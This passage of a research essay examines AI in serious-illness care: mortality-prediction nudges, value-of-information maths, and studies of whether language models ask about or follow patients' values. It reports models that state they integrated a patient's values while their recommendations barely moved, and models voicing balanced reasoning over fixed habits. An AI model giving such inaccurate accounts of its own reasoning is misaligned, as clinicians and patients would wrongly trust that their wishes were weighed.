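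A greater danger is that doctors will take the prediction as an answer about what the patient wants. One of the doctors interviewed by Postill and colleagues imagined an AI system predicting that a patient had six months to live: "Then we would be changing into palliative care, talking about the patient's wishes." The doctor also mentioned the patient's consent, but put the change of plan first. Of the 1,166 high-risk patients who answered the survey in the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 62.1% said they were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer. As with the woman's "do everything", a doctor would need to ask what they meant. Still, their answers give little support for assuming that patients on the list mostly wanted comfort.

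Telling patients about the flag can also reveal more than they want to know. In that survey, 88.3% of patients wanted "all the details" from their care team, so more than one in ten didn't. A doctor who opens with "the computer has flagged you" gives such a patient a prognosis before asking whether he wants one. The doctors in the Canadian study thought patients should choose whether to know how much time they had left. A clinician can respect that choice by treating the flag as a private reminder and starting the conversation by asking permission, as Ariadne Labs' guide recommends.

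### Counting conversations

A recorded conversation could be a half-hour discussion of a patient's fears or a template filled in between appointments. The Pennsylvania emails showed clinicians how their counts compared with their colleagues', with different wording for those who had recorded fewer than eight conversations in four weeks and for the ten who had recorded the most. A busy doctor could raise her count by having short, shallow conversations or by choosing patients who are easy to talk to.

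One reply is that the template follows the conversation guide, so a doctor who completes it honestly has asked most of the important questions. Patients also rated their discussions as better in the early outpatient version of Jumpstart, so a prompt can increase both the number and the quality of discussions. But that prompt gave clinicians information from the patient, which a mortality score can't provide. Takvorian and colleagues acknowledge that documentation is a weak measure of quality and of whether care matches the patient's goals. Li, Ferrell and colleagues examined quality in a separate analysis of the Pennsylvania research, *Impact of Behavioral Nudges on the Quality of Serious Illness Conversations*.

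A hospital could check quality without much extra work. It could ask a random sample of patients, a few days later, whether anyone had talked with them about what mattered most and whether the written summary was right. It could also have a reviewer compare notes from before and after the prompts were introduced, without knowing which were which, to see whether the later notes recorded patients' own reasons less often. Neither check would need a survey done close to the time of death, which proved very difficult in the Boston trial.

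### Errors that fall on some patients more than others

A model that predicts death from recorded illnesses and blood tests can use only the illnesses that were diagnosed and the tests that were done. If people with less access to care have less complete records, the model may underestimate their risk. Those who die would then be less likely to have been flagged, and doctors would get fewer reminders to talk to these patients about their goals.

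The results so far are somewhat reassuring about what happens after an algorithm flags a patient. In Pennsylvania, the prompts had a larger effect for patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Clinicians recorded conversations at 5.2% of these patients' appointments with the prompts and 0.9% without. Manz and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have counteracted clinicians' biases about whom to approach. In St Louis, documented discussions were more common with the prompts among both Black patients (70% against 33%) and white patients (57% against 14%), although each group had only about 20 Black patients.

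However, these figures don't show whether the model was equally accurate for everyone. A hospital could have excellent results among the Medicaid patients it flagged and still miss most of those who were about to die. To check, it would have to calculate what share of the patients in each group who died within 180 days had been flagged. If the share were 60% for one group and 40% for another, prompting doctors more often about flagged patients would widen the gap. The hospital could then lower the threshold for the second group, improve the model, or add a trigger that doesn't depend on the score, such as a change of treatment.

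### When saving money becomes the goal

Chemotherapy in the last two weeks of life is expensive and rarely helps, so hospitals have a financial reason to want more of these conversations. Manz and colleagues call the fall in late treatment a reduction in low-value care, and suggest that the system could appeal to practices whose payment depends on performance. Clinicians told Krishnamurthy and colleagues that one benefit of shared predictions might be fewer aggressive procedures at the end of life.

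If a hospital judges its prompts by how much treatment they prevent, it will count it as a failure when a patient carefully considers her options and asks for the next drug. Its doctors may notice which answers their managers prefer. Patients would have good reason to distrust the question, particularly if they belong to a group that doctors already offer less treatment.

In its defence, the Pennsylvania system included no instruction to stop treatment. Hospice use and intensive care didn't change, so there is little sign that clinicians steered patients away from care in general. Doctors also often overestimate how long patients will live, and a patient who agrees to chemotherapy because of that mistake hasn't really chosen it. Fewer such treatments would be an improvement even if nobody were trying to save money.

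The trial can't show whether that explains the fall, because the researchers didn't compare late treatment with what each patient had wanted. Many patients say they would accept chemotherapy near the end of life for even one more week, so some of those who went without it may have wanted it. A hospital could check the records of patients who had a conversation and then died, to see whether requests for more treatment were followed as reliably as requests for less.

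## How could an AI system recognise that a decision depends on the patient's values?

An AI system would have to examine the decision itself, because a predicted risk of death can't show which decisions are preference-sensitive. It could look in guidelines and notes for signs that a decision depends on the patient's values. It could also check whether its own recommendation changes when it assumes different values, or calculate how much the patient would gain from being asked about hers.

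### Signs in guidelines and notes

Many guideline authors use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which labels each recommendation strong or weak. Newer guidelines usually call the weak ones conditional. Guyatt explains in *Going from evidence to recommendations* that most informed patients would choose a strongly recommended option. When a recommendation is weak, patients' choices will vary with their values, and clinicians must make sure the care fits those values.

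Software can often identify whether a recommendation is strong or conditional from its verb. *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow’s Milk*, a guideline on milk allergy, uses "recommends" for strong recommendations and "suggests" for conditional ones. If a cancer guideline "suggested" second-line chemotherapy for patients like the 78-year-old woman, software could alert her oncologist that many informed patients would decline it, and prompt him to ask what she wants.

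The conditional label will also flag some decisions that don't depend on the patient's values, because panels use it for other reasons too. The *UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis* lists three: a close balance between benefits and harms, poor evidence and high cost. Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 7*, advise panels to make nearly all recommendations conditional when the evidence is of low certainty. A cheap, gentle treatment that nobody has studied properly could therefore get the same label as a harsh one that some patients would want and others would refuse. Most GRADE recommendations are conditional, according to *Personalised decision-making in hepatocellular carcinoma*, so software that asked about the patient's values every time it saw the label would ask most of the time.

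A guideline panel's explanation of a recommendation may help more than the recommendation's label. Guyatt and colleagues want panels to state the values behind each recommendation. If a panel assumed that patients would accept severe fatigue in return for a few more months of life, the oncologist knows to ask whether this patient would.

A strong recommendation can also be wrong for a particular patient, as a routine eye examination might be for the woman in the clinic. Software that relied on the label "strong" would not flag such cases.

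Clinical notes also contain signs that a decision depends on the patient's values. To find realistic cases for an experiment on how language models respond to patients' values, *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) used a keyword search of 98,759 notes that community health workers, pharmacists and care coordinators had written about people on Medicaid. The program sorted the notes by medical field, then looked for four groups of signals.

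| Group | Examples of keywords |
|---|---|
| Multiple options | "options", "versus", "we discussed" |
| Patient preferences | "patient wants", "patient declined", "goals" |
| Clinical trade-offs | "risk", "side effect", "balance", "burden" |
| Shared decision-making | "informed consent", "counseled", "risks and benefits" |

For the program to flag it, a note had to contain at least three signals from at least two groups. Only 69 notes did, about one in 1,400. Nobody has validated the method externally, so it isn't clear how many of the 69 involved a real choice about values, or how many other notes with such a choice the program missed.

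Keywords can lead to errors in both directions. "Counseled patient with diabetes about fall risk and poor balance" contains three signals from two groups, but no decision that depends on values. "Second-line carboplatin to start Monday" contains no signals, although the decision to start treatment may depend on the patient's values. The keywords mostly appear after somebody has noticed a choice and discussed it, but a reminder would be most useful when nobody has.

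### Supposing the opposite values

An AI system that gives recommendations can test directly whether they depend on the patient's values. It drafts one recommendation assuming the woman would put up with almost anything for more time, and another assuming she wants a clear head above all. If the first is to start the drug and the second is to hold off, the decision depends on her values and somebody needs to ask about them. If both are the same, the system can go ahead without asking about those two values.

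*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) applies a similar idea from research on collective decisions to language models. That research distinguishes possible outcomes, which could result given what is known of people's preferences, from necessary ones, which result whatever the unknown preferences are. Missing preferences therefore matter only if they affect which action is acceptable.

The medical version so far concerns facts. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), a language model reads a note and marks each input to a risk score as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculates the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. Suppose five points mean high risk, the known facts give two, and two unknown facts could add one point each. The score can't reach five, so there is no need to ask about either. The program asks the clinician only about unknown facts that could change the risk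 category.

Varying a patient's unknown values is harder than varying unknown facts, because a risk score has a fixed list of inputs and there is no such list of what a patient might value. A system that tries only "longer life" and "comfort" may miss that a patient's decision depends on staying out of hospital or sparing her daughter the driving. It can try more pairs of values, but they have to be plausible, because almost any recommendation would change for an imaginary patient who wants to die as soon as possible.

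When several values matter, the system has to choose which one to ask about. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a method for choosing among missing facts, which is to ask about the one that best separates the remaining possible answers. For the woman in the clinic, a question about mental clarity would probably separate the options better than one about cost.

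The test depends on how the model's recommendations respond to patients' values. If a model suggests chemotherapy whatever the patient wants, the decision will look as though it doesn't depend on values. A model that adapts too readily to stated preferences could make a decision look more dependent on values than it is, for example by recommending against antibiotics for someone who "prefers natural remedies". Developers can check for both errors by running the test on decisions where they already know whether values matter, such as breast surgery and meningitis treatment. They should also repeat each prompt without changing the values, since some models give different answers to the same question by chance.

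There is little evidence that models can do this well. Basu tried to make GPT-5.2's recommendations follow patients' values more closely by having it explain, after each one, what it would recommend to a patient with the opposite values. The share of recommendations that moved in the expected direction stayed at half. This result comes from one heart patient's case, and an explanation given after the recommendation came too late to help much.

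### What is an answer worth?

A flip shows that the patient's values could change the decision, but it doesn't show whether a better choice would gain the patient a day or a year. Decision theorists calculate the size of this gain as the value of information, which is how much better the average outcome would be if the decision-maker knew the patient's values before choosing.

Here is the calculation for the woman in the clinic, with invented numbers. Chemotherapy would give her 12 months on average, 70% of them burdened by side effects and symptoms. Comfort care would give her 8 months, 10% of them burdened. Let w be how much of its worth a month loses when it is burdened. If w is 0, she values a burdened month as much as a good one, and if w is 1, a burdened month is worth nothing to her. The options then score:

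chemotherapy = 12 × (1 − 0.7w) = 12 − 8.4w

comfort care = 8 × (1 − 0.1w) = 8 − 0.8w

The scores are in weighted months, meaning months adjusted for how much she values them.

| w | Chemotherapy | Comfort care | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | Chemotherapy |
| 0.25 | 9.9 | 7.8 | Chemotherapy |
| 0.53 | 7.6 | 7.6 | About equal |
| 0.75 | 5.7 | 7.4 | Comfort care |
| 1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | Comfort care |

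Suppose the oncologist knows nothing about w, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Chemotherapy then averages 7.8 weighted months and comfort care 7.6, so a system that had to choose without asking would recommend chemotherapy. But the 47% of patients with a w above 0.53 would have done better with comfort care.

For those patients, the loss is the gap between the two scores, 7.6w − 4. It rises steadily from zero at the crossing point to 3.6 weighted months at w = 1, so it averages 1.8. Since 47% of patients are in this group, knowing w before choosing is worth 0.47 × 1.8, or about 0.85 weighted months per patient. The choice matters a great deal to most patients, even though the two options have similar average scores, because some patients do much better with one option and others with the other.

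Asking patients about their values would matter less if the drug were better. If chemotherapy gave 20 months instead of 12, with the same share of those months burdened, only 9% of patients would do better with comfort care, and the value of asking would fall to about 0.05 weighted months.

With some treatments, the better option is the same however much weight, w, the patient puts on avoiding burdened months. Suppose an otherwise healthy 30-year-old has bacterial meningitis, an infection around the brain that is usually fatal without antibiotics. With antibiotics he would live another 480 months on average, 10% of them burdened by lasting damage such as hearing loss. Without them he would live for half a month, all of it burdened. Antibiotics score 480 − 48w, and going without them scores 0.5 − 0.5w. Even at w = 1, the scores are 432 and 0, so stopping to find out w would only delay treatment.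 The man could still refuse treatment, and the answer might be different for someone already dying of cancer who had asked for comfort care only.

The model leaves out much of what the woman told her oncologist. It gives all burdens the same weight, though she can bear nausea much better than muddled thinking. It counts every month equally, though she cares far more about June than November. It also has only two options, and she chose a third, to wait until after the graduation.

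Other simplifications would matter for other patients. Many of the people Fried and colleagues interviewed considered some states worse than death, which the model can't represent because w stops at 1. Some patients accept chemotherapy for the small chance of a much longer life, which average survival hides. The model also assumes that w exists before anyone asks about it and that the patient's answer reveals it exactly. Neither assumption is quite true if patients partly construct their preferences during the conversation.

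So nobody should choose a treatment by asking a patient for her w. The calculation is more useful for deciding whether to ask about her preferences, because the inputs then only need to be roughly right. It still requires survival figures and an estimate of how much patients' preferences are likely to vary. A language model could easily make up plausible figures, so the system should show where they came from and how far they would have to change before the question was no longer worth asking.

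### Do models ask before they answer?

Language models used to be poor at asking for information. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) turned medical exam questions into simulated consultations. A model received the patient's age, gender and main complaint. Before picking an answer, it could question a second program that held the rest of the record.

Letting models ask questions before answering made them less accurate, by 11.3% on average relative to answering at once from the same information. GPT-3.5 got 45.6% of one set of questions right when it answered at once, 42.2% when it could ask first, and 55.8% when it had the full record. Most of the time the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for details that weren't in the record, and these exchanges seemed to make its final answer worse. Its accuracy rose to 50.2% when the researchers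 had it reason about and rate its confidence before each turn, and combined three of these ratings.

Those models are now old. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models sort reports of patient safety incidents, 1,362 cases lacked a fact the model needed. Recent Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked an average of about one question per case, which was roughly the right number. Three models specialised for medicine almost never asked any. A small Llama model asked four or more questions in most cases but recovered very few of the missing facts, so the number of questions is a poor measure of whether a model has noticed what is missing.

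Both benchmarks test missing facts, and so does most of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Doctors wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and +10 points, and a model's score is its total divided by the maximum it could have earned. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe context-seeking, one of the benchmark's seven themes, as noticing when important clinical details are missing and asking for them. They work for a company that sells a medical assistant and tested their own product, so their paper is more reliable on how the benchmark works than on which assistant is best.

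Prompts can improve performance on tests of this kind. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes an instruction to identify missing information that "could materially change the answer" and to ask focused questions when needed. All four models tested with it scored higher on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark. The instruction could also cover patients' values, which can change the answer too, but a higher overall score doesn't show that the models asked about them.

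*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cuts the second half of the user's last message from 50 HealthBench conversations and checks whether the model notices that something is missing. A cut might occasionally remove a preference, but the test doesn't distinguish missing preferences from missing symptoms. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), models can also decline to decide, but their questions still uncover hidden facts about the patient.

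Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, did test missing preferences. They gave simulated users hidden preferences about how a model should explain its answer, such as how much jargon or empathy to use, and allowed the model up to five turns to discover them. The researchers scored 21 models on ten sets of questions, using this formula:

score = 100 × (after asking − generic answer) / (preferences given in advance − generic answer)

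A score of 100 means the model did as well by asking as it would have with a full list of the user's preferences. A score below zero means the user would have been better off with the generic answer. Scores were below zero in 61 of 210 combinations of model and question set (29.0%). On medical exam questions, five of the 21 models scored below zero, and scores ranged from −26.9 for GPT-4.1 to 35.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

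Models were also less accurate when they had to ask about preferences. Across all the question sets, they answered 65.2% of questions correctly when they ignored preferences, 61.8% when they had a list of them, and 60.1% when they had to discover them by asking. The drop was largest in mathematics.

PrefDisco is about values only in a limited sense, since the researchers acknowledge that it covers preferences about communication and not about content. A patient may want plain language and reassurance, but the right answer to an exam question is the same for every patient. In a preference-sensitive decision, the right answer can depend on what the patient wants.

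None of these benchmarks isolates the mistake that matters most for the woman in the clinic. A model could ask for her kidney function and calculate the correct dose of carboplatin without ever finding out whether she wants the drug. A test for this mistake would give the model every relevant fact except her values. It would also include cases like meningitis, where a good model shouldn't ask about values, so that a model couldn't pass by asking everyone. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) suggests how to score it. The examiner lists the essential questions beforehand, and extra questions can't make up for missing one of them. Only models that avoid unnecessary questions can get the best marks.

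Real conversations could supply some of the cases. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of people's health questions to chatbots, describes users who ask for a recommendation and only later mention that a clinician has already ruled it out because of their circumstances. Some of those circumstances are facts, such as a genetic cause for an abnormal blood test, but others may be values the user didn't think to mention.

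### When asking costs too much

Sometimes asking a question would harm the patient more than the answer would help. Urgency is the clearest reason not to ask. One HealthBench conversation involves a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis whose oxygen level keeps dropping. According to Ravichandran and colleagues, a model earns points in that conversation for not seeking unnecessary context and for saying early and clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

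Second-line chemotherapy is rarely that urgent. Even if the woman lost a full week of good life to a week's delay, that would be about 0.23 months, well below the 0.85 months that her answer is worth in the invented example.

Distress is harder to measure in the same units. A question about trading time for comfort can upset a patient, but software that recognises the question is open can tell her oncologist instead of asking her directly. The oncologist knows what the patient has already heard.

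A system can also set out both possibilities, as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* suggests when it asks for useful guidance under explicit assumptions. It might tell the oncologist that starting the drug now fits a patient who wants as much time as possible, and that waiting fits one who wants a clear head in June. This takes no extra turn of conversation and doesn't press anyone for an answer. A busy doctor may read only the first half, so the system shouldn't always put the same option first.

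People may mind being asked questions less than designers fear. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had people discuss their own health questions with chatbots that asked for context. In interviews, participants valued the chatbots' questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a further study, 130 people tried an ordinary Gemini model and a version designed to ask more questions, without knowing which was which. They found the version that asked more to be more helpful and better suited to their situation. It also showed its best answer so far beside the conversation, so people could read one before they had finished answering questions.

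The researchers work for Google, which makes both chatbots. The questions were mostly about missing facts, such as the details of someone's knee pain or headaches. People who willingly describe a headache to a chatbot may feel differently when it asks what they would go through to live longer.

Repeated questions soon stop being useful. In the invented example, suppose the oncologist asks the woman only whether a burdened month would be worth less than half a good one to her. If she says yes, he recommends comfort care, and if she says no, chemotherapy. That one rough answer captures almost all of the 0.85 weighted months, and knowing her exact w would add about two hours. A system that keeps asking to refine its estimate would tire her for almost no benefit.

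The patient's record may also already contain the answer, so software should search it before asking. An old answer makes a new one less valuable, but still useful. About four in five of the patients in Jabbarian's study gave the same answer a month later. Suppose an old note is right that often about which side of the crossing point the woman is on, whatever the value of w. Following the note would be worth about 0.47 weighted months, and asking again would add another 0.38, which is enough to justify a short question about whether her earlier answer still holds.

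## What do language models recommend when no preference is stated, and when one is?

An AI system that recommends a treatment without knowing what the patient values is implicitly guessing at those values. In the invented example, recommending chemotherapy assumes that a burdened month is worth more than about half as much to the woman as an unburdened one, even if nobody chose that figure and the advice doesn't mention it. Her oncologist may see only a sentence recommending carboplatin as the next step.

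In a 2024 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues distinguish the probability of an outcome from its utility, a number for how much somebody values it. A treatment decision depends on both, but people rarely state the utilities.

Their example is growth hormone. Treatment is clearly right for an 8-year-old who is very short, makes little growth hormone and has a mutation that explains the deficiency. A 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height is a harder case, particularly because his hormone level counts as low in the United States but normal in many other countries. A doctor might doubt that two years of daily injections are worth the risk of rare side effects when the boy may gain little or no height. The boy might want the injections even if he gained only 2 cm, and his insurer might disagree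 with both of them.

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write about the older boy in three roles. As his doctor, it strongly recommended treatment. As the insurer, it refused to pay, and as his parents, it told him that his height didn't matter. The prompts dictated two of these positions by instructing GPT-4 to seek approval as the doctor and to discourage the boy as his parents. As the insurer, GPT-4 was instructed only to reply to the doctor, but it still refused. One letter per role can't show what GPT-4 would usually recommend, but the letters do show that assigning a role can introduce values the prompt didn't state.

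Values also enter during training. Developers choose the text a model learns from, then hire people to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those ranked highly. For InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did this work. If such contractors preferred answers that offered one more treatment, a model could become more likely to suggest further chemotherapy to cancer patients, even if no one had decided that they should get more of it.

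Even an estimate of kidney function involves value judgements. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the standard equation for Black patients, which was meant to make it more accurate. Hospitals began to object, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. Asking a patient about her goals could establish whether she wants carboplatin, though it wouldn't resolve the dispute over the equation.

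### Four models and 13 conditions

Basu measured what four models recommend with and without a stated preference, using two of the cases found by the keyword search: a patient on chemotherapy who had no primary care, and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received 13 versions of each case, for a total of 104 trials. One version stated no preference, and the other 12 each added a sentence from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" or a wish for the safest option. These statements came in opposing pairs about length of life, risk, cost, natural treatment, treatment burden and involvement in decisions.

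The models gave a recommendation and rated its aggressiveness from 1 (most conservative) to 5. A model's default is the rating it gave when no patient preference was stated.

| Model | Default, cancer case | Default, heart case | Average shift after a statement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
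| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

Averaged over both cases, the default ratings ranged from 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro to 3.5 for GPT-5.2. If these ratings reflect real differences in treatment, a hospital that switched models could change the advice given to every patient whose wishes nobody had recorded.

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values every time. This is weak evidence that they used them, because the prompt told the models to integrate any stated values and gave them a true-or-false box to fill in. To measure how far the advice itself moved, Basu used an index:

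sensitivity = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

Sensitivity is the shift divided by 4, the largest shift a five-point scale allows. Average sensitivity ranged from 0.13 to 0.27, so the models moved 13% to 27% of the maximum on average. The paper's text gives 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by 4 a second time.

The corrected figures still understate how responsive the models were, because four of the 12 statements, such as a wish to hear all the options, weren't expected to change aggressiveness. Over the other eight, the average shift was about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

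The models' scores could also change more in one direction than the other. Claude and Gemini both started at 2, so they could fall by only one point. They rose by an average of two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible. When the patient put quality of life first, Claude moved by half a point and Gemini didn't move. GPT-5.2, which started higher, moved more for quality of life (one point) than for longevity (half a point). A small shift can therefore mean that the patient asked for roughly what the model was already recommending. The default matters more for a patient who wants something else and has no chance to say so.

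### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then tried six ways to make GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. The table shows the sensitivity index converted back into points on the rating scale, summed over the 12 statements.

| Change to the prompt | Total movement | Shifts in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 7 points | 4 of 8 |
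| Score each option in a decision matrix | 11 points | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what would change under opposite values | 11 points | 4 of 8 |
| Give examples of how values should change advice | 11 points | 4 of 8 |
| Have an "ethics auditor" check the answer | 8 points | 4 of 8 |
| Have the model rate its own default first | 11 points | 5 of 8 |

Listing the patient's values first slightly lowered sensitivity, but only because of a one-point difference on one statement. With either the decision matrix or the self-rating, one more statement moved the advice in the expected direction. None of the six changes had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

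The auditor couldn't have improved the advice, because Basu recorded its comments without letting GPT-5.2 revise anything. That part of the experiment was in effect a second run of the original prompt, and two of the 13 ratings still changed. Listing the values first also changed two ratings, so its effect looks the same as ordinary variation between runs.

Basu presents this study as a pilot. It has two cases, one run of each version, and ratings that no clinician has checked. A model could switch to a drug that suits the patient better and still rate both drugs 3, or change its rating while recommending much the same thing. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians.

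### When should a stated value change the advice?

Basu treats the small shifts as a form of misalignment, because the models' answers included claims to have considered the patient's values, but their ratings barely changed. If the woman in the oncology clinic says she needs a clear head in June, advice about starting the drug should change a lot. Mentioning her wishes and then giving the same recommendation would be harmful, because it could persuade her oncologist that the software had taken them into account.

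But some statements should barely change the advice. If the patient with chest discomfort prefers natural approaches, a doctor should still recommend tests for a heart attack. Under Basu's scoring, however, a model should give a less aggressive recommendation here, and a more aggressive one when cost is no concern, although the best treatment may be cheap.

DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the expected direction for all eight statements, the best score in the study. When the patient preferred natural treatment, its rating fell from 3 to 1, the lowest possible, in both cases. That might be a good response to the cancer patient and a dangerous one to the patient with chest discomfort. The scores don't distinguish between the two, so they are not enough reason to choose DeepSeek-R1. A fairer test would have clinicians decide beforehand, for each case, which statements should change the recommendation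 and which should change only how the model explains it.

### Tests with more cases and newer models

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had models make choices instead of rating themselves. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options and a statement of what the patient or surrogate wanted. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each once.

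The physicians often disagreed, with neither option getting more than 70% of their votes in 24 of the 50 cases. The typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a reader could easily mistake a fixed habit for a fresh judgment about the patient. Even when the researchers stopped telling the models to choose, about 99% of responses recommended one of the options.

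The researchers also reversed the sentences about values in each case and tested three models again. The recommendation changed 23% of the time, compared with 3% when they repeated the original case and under 9% when they only reworded it. So the models did respond to the content of the values. As in Basu's experiment, it isn't clear how many of the unchanged recommendations should have changed.

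To estimate each model's priorities, Chandak and colleagues labelled which option in each case served the patient's wishes (autonomy), the patient's interests, the avoidance of harm, and fairness to others. They then calculated how much weight on each of these values best explained the model's choices. Autonomy got 43.7% of the weight in the physicians' pooled choices, compared with between 6.1% and 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

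The other eight models were within the range of the individual physicians. The exact percentages are uncertain, since the top value changed for six of the 12 models when other physicians relabelled the cases. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro still remained the furthest from the physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and their priorities may not match those of patients.

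Models don't always answer so consistently when a prompt is repeated. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave four short cases to six older models, five times each. Some models changed their recommendation in two of the five runs. The models also disagreed with each other. Three usually recommended restarting a blood thinner before sending home a patient who had just had a bleeding ulcer, and three usually recommended waiting. The prompts were brief and said little about what the patient wanted, so they may have given the models less information than Chandak's did.

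*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 67 real patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery. An aneurysm may never burst, and treating it carries its own risks. The hospital's specialists had recommended treatment for 18 patients and observation for the rest. The researchers gave the models each case as a clinical description, as a neutral account in the patient's voice, and as the same account with a sentence about the patient's fears. The table shows how many of the 67 patients each model recommended treating, based on its most common answer in five runs.

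| Model | Clinical description | Patient, neutral | Patient afraid of treatment | Patient afraid of leaving it untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 21 | 24 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23 | 24 | 15 | 19 |

With the clinical description, all three models recommended treatment more often than the specialists did, though for Claude the difference could be due to chance. ChatGPT leaned towards treatment regardless of how the researchers presented the case. Gemini recommended treatment slightly more often when patients were afraid of it, which is hard to explain as either respect for their wishes or flattery. Claude recommended it less often when patients were afraid, mainly because it declined to commit either way in 13 cases.

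Across the three models, the patient's fear moved a recommendation towards the specialists' choice 10 times and away from it 18 times. But fear isn't a preference, since somebody can be terrified of an operation and still want it. A doctor would therefore ask what the patient was afraid of before changing the plan. Declining to commit might be the right response if the model then asked that question. The specialists' choice is also an imperfect standard, because specialists make value judgements when they decide finely balanced cases.

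Models may also follow some patients' values more readily than others. Outside medicine, *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found it harder to steer models towards priorities such as putting one's own success first, which conflict with their tendency to favour considerate behaviour. If this also applies to medical advice, a patient who wants every possible treatment, even if it burdens her family, might get advice less faithful to her values than one who doesn't want to be a burden. The study used invented scenarios, so this is only a reason to test for the problem.

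### Labels for a model's values

A 2026 paper in *NEJM AI* proposed a "Values In the Model" label, which would tell clinicians and patients which values a system tends to favour. According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Isaac Kohane of Harvard led the paper. He is also an author of the review by Yu and colleagues and the study by Chandak and colleagues, so some of the evidence for labels comes from people who support them.

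The trade article *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes how a value label for clinical AI would work. Developers would disclose any viewpoint they had built in, such as maximising a hospital's income. Testers would then run the system on a large set of cases in which values conflict and compare its choices with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. The label might show that a system favours intervention, or that it agrees with most insurers more often than with most patients.

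The disclosure would be useful where money is involved. In one of the article's examples, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that is paid for each service recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and perhaps physiotherapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so his doctor couldn't detect the financial motive from the advice alone.

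A single score for the whole model would hide differences between cases, though. GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in Basu's heart case than in the cancer case, and two cases are far too few to tell whether that holds for heart disease and cancer in general. A label can also go out of date. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* (2026) warns that the tendencies it found in three models may change as companies update them. Developers may also train later models on the published test cases, so testers would have to keep writing new ones.

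The instructions a hospital adds can matter as much as the model. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models gave more weight to autonomy and the patient's benefit when an individual or a medical team was deciding than when a committee was deciding. Testers would therefore need to examine the system as the hospital uses it. They also shouldn't rely on a model's description of itself, since nobody has shown that GPT-5.2's description of its defaults in Basu's experiment matched its behaviour.

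No label could show what a particular patient wants. If most patients in the test library preferred comfort and the model recommended it, its label would look good even to an oncologist whose own patient wanted more time. A label that described only the model's defaults would also omit whether its advice changes once the patient states that wish. Testers could separately report how often the recommendation changed when it should have and how often it changed when it shouldn't have.

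## Can an AI system hold the conversation itself?

A chatbot could ask patients what they want at any hour, without waiting for a free half-hour in the clinic. In one Boston emergency department, most older patients who tried a short spoken interview with an AI system finished it and found it acceptable. The researchers didn't measure whether the answers improved anyone's care.

Software can also help when a clinician holds the conversation. It can prepare the patient, let the clinician practise, or summarise what the patient said. These uses can go wrong in different ways, so a good result in one is weak evidence that the others will work.

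### Preparing the patient

*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that helps people in Taiwan write an advance directive. The researchers first sat in on five group consultations at a hospital, then built three chatbots that imitate what the doctors, nurses and social workers did. The first interviews users about their values and asks for more when an answer lacks detail. The second answers questions from a database that doctors have checked. The third goes through the consequences of each option, including side effects, cost and the work for caregivers, before the user decides.

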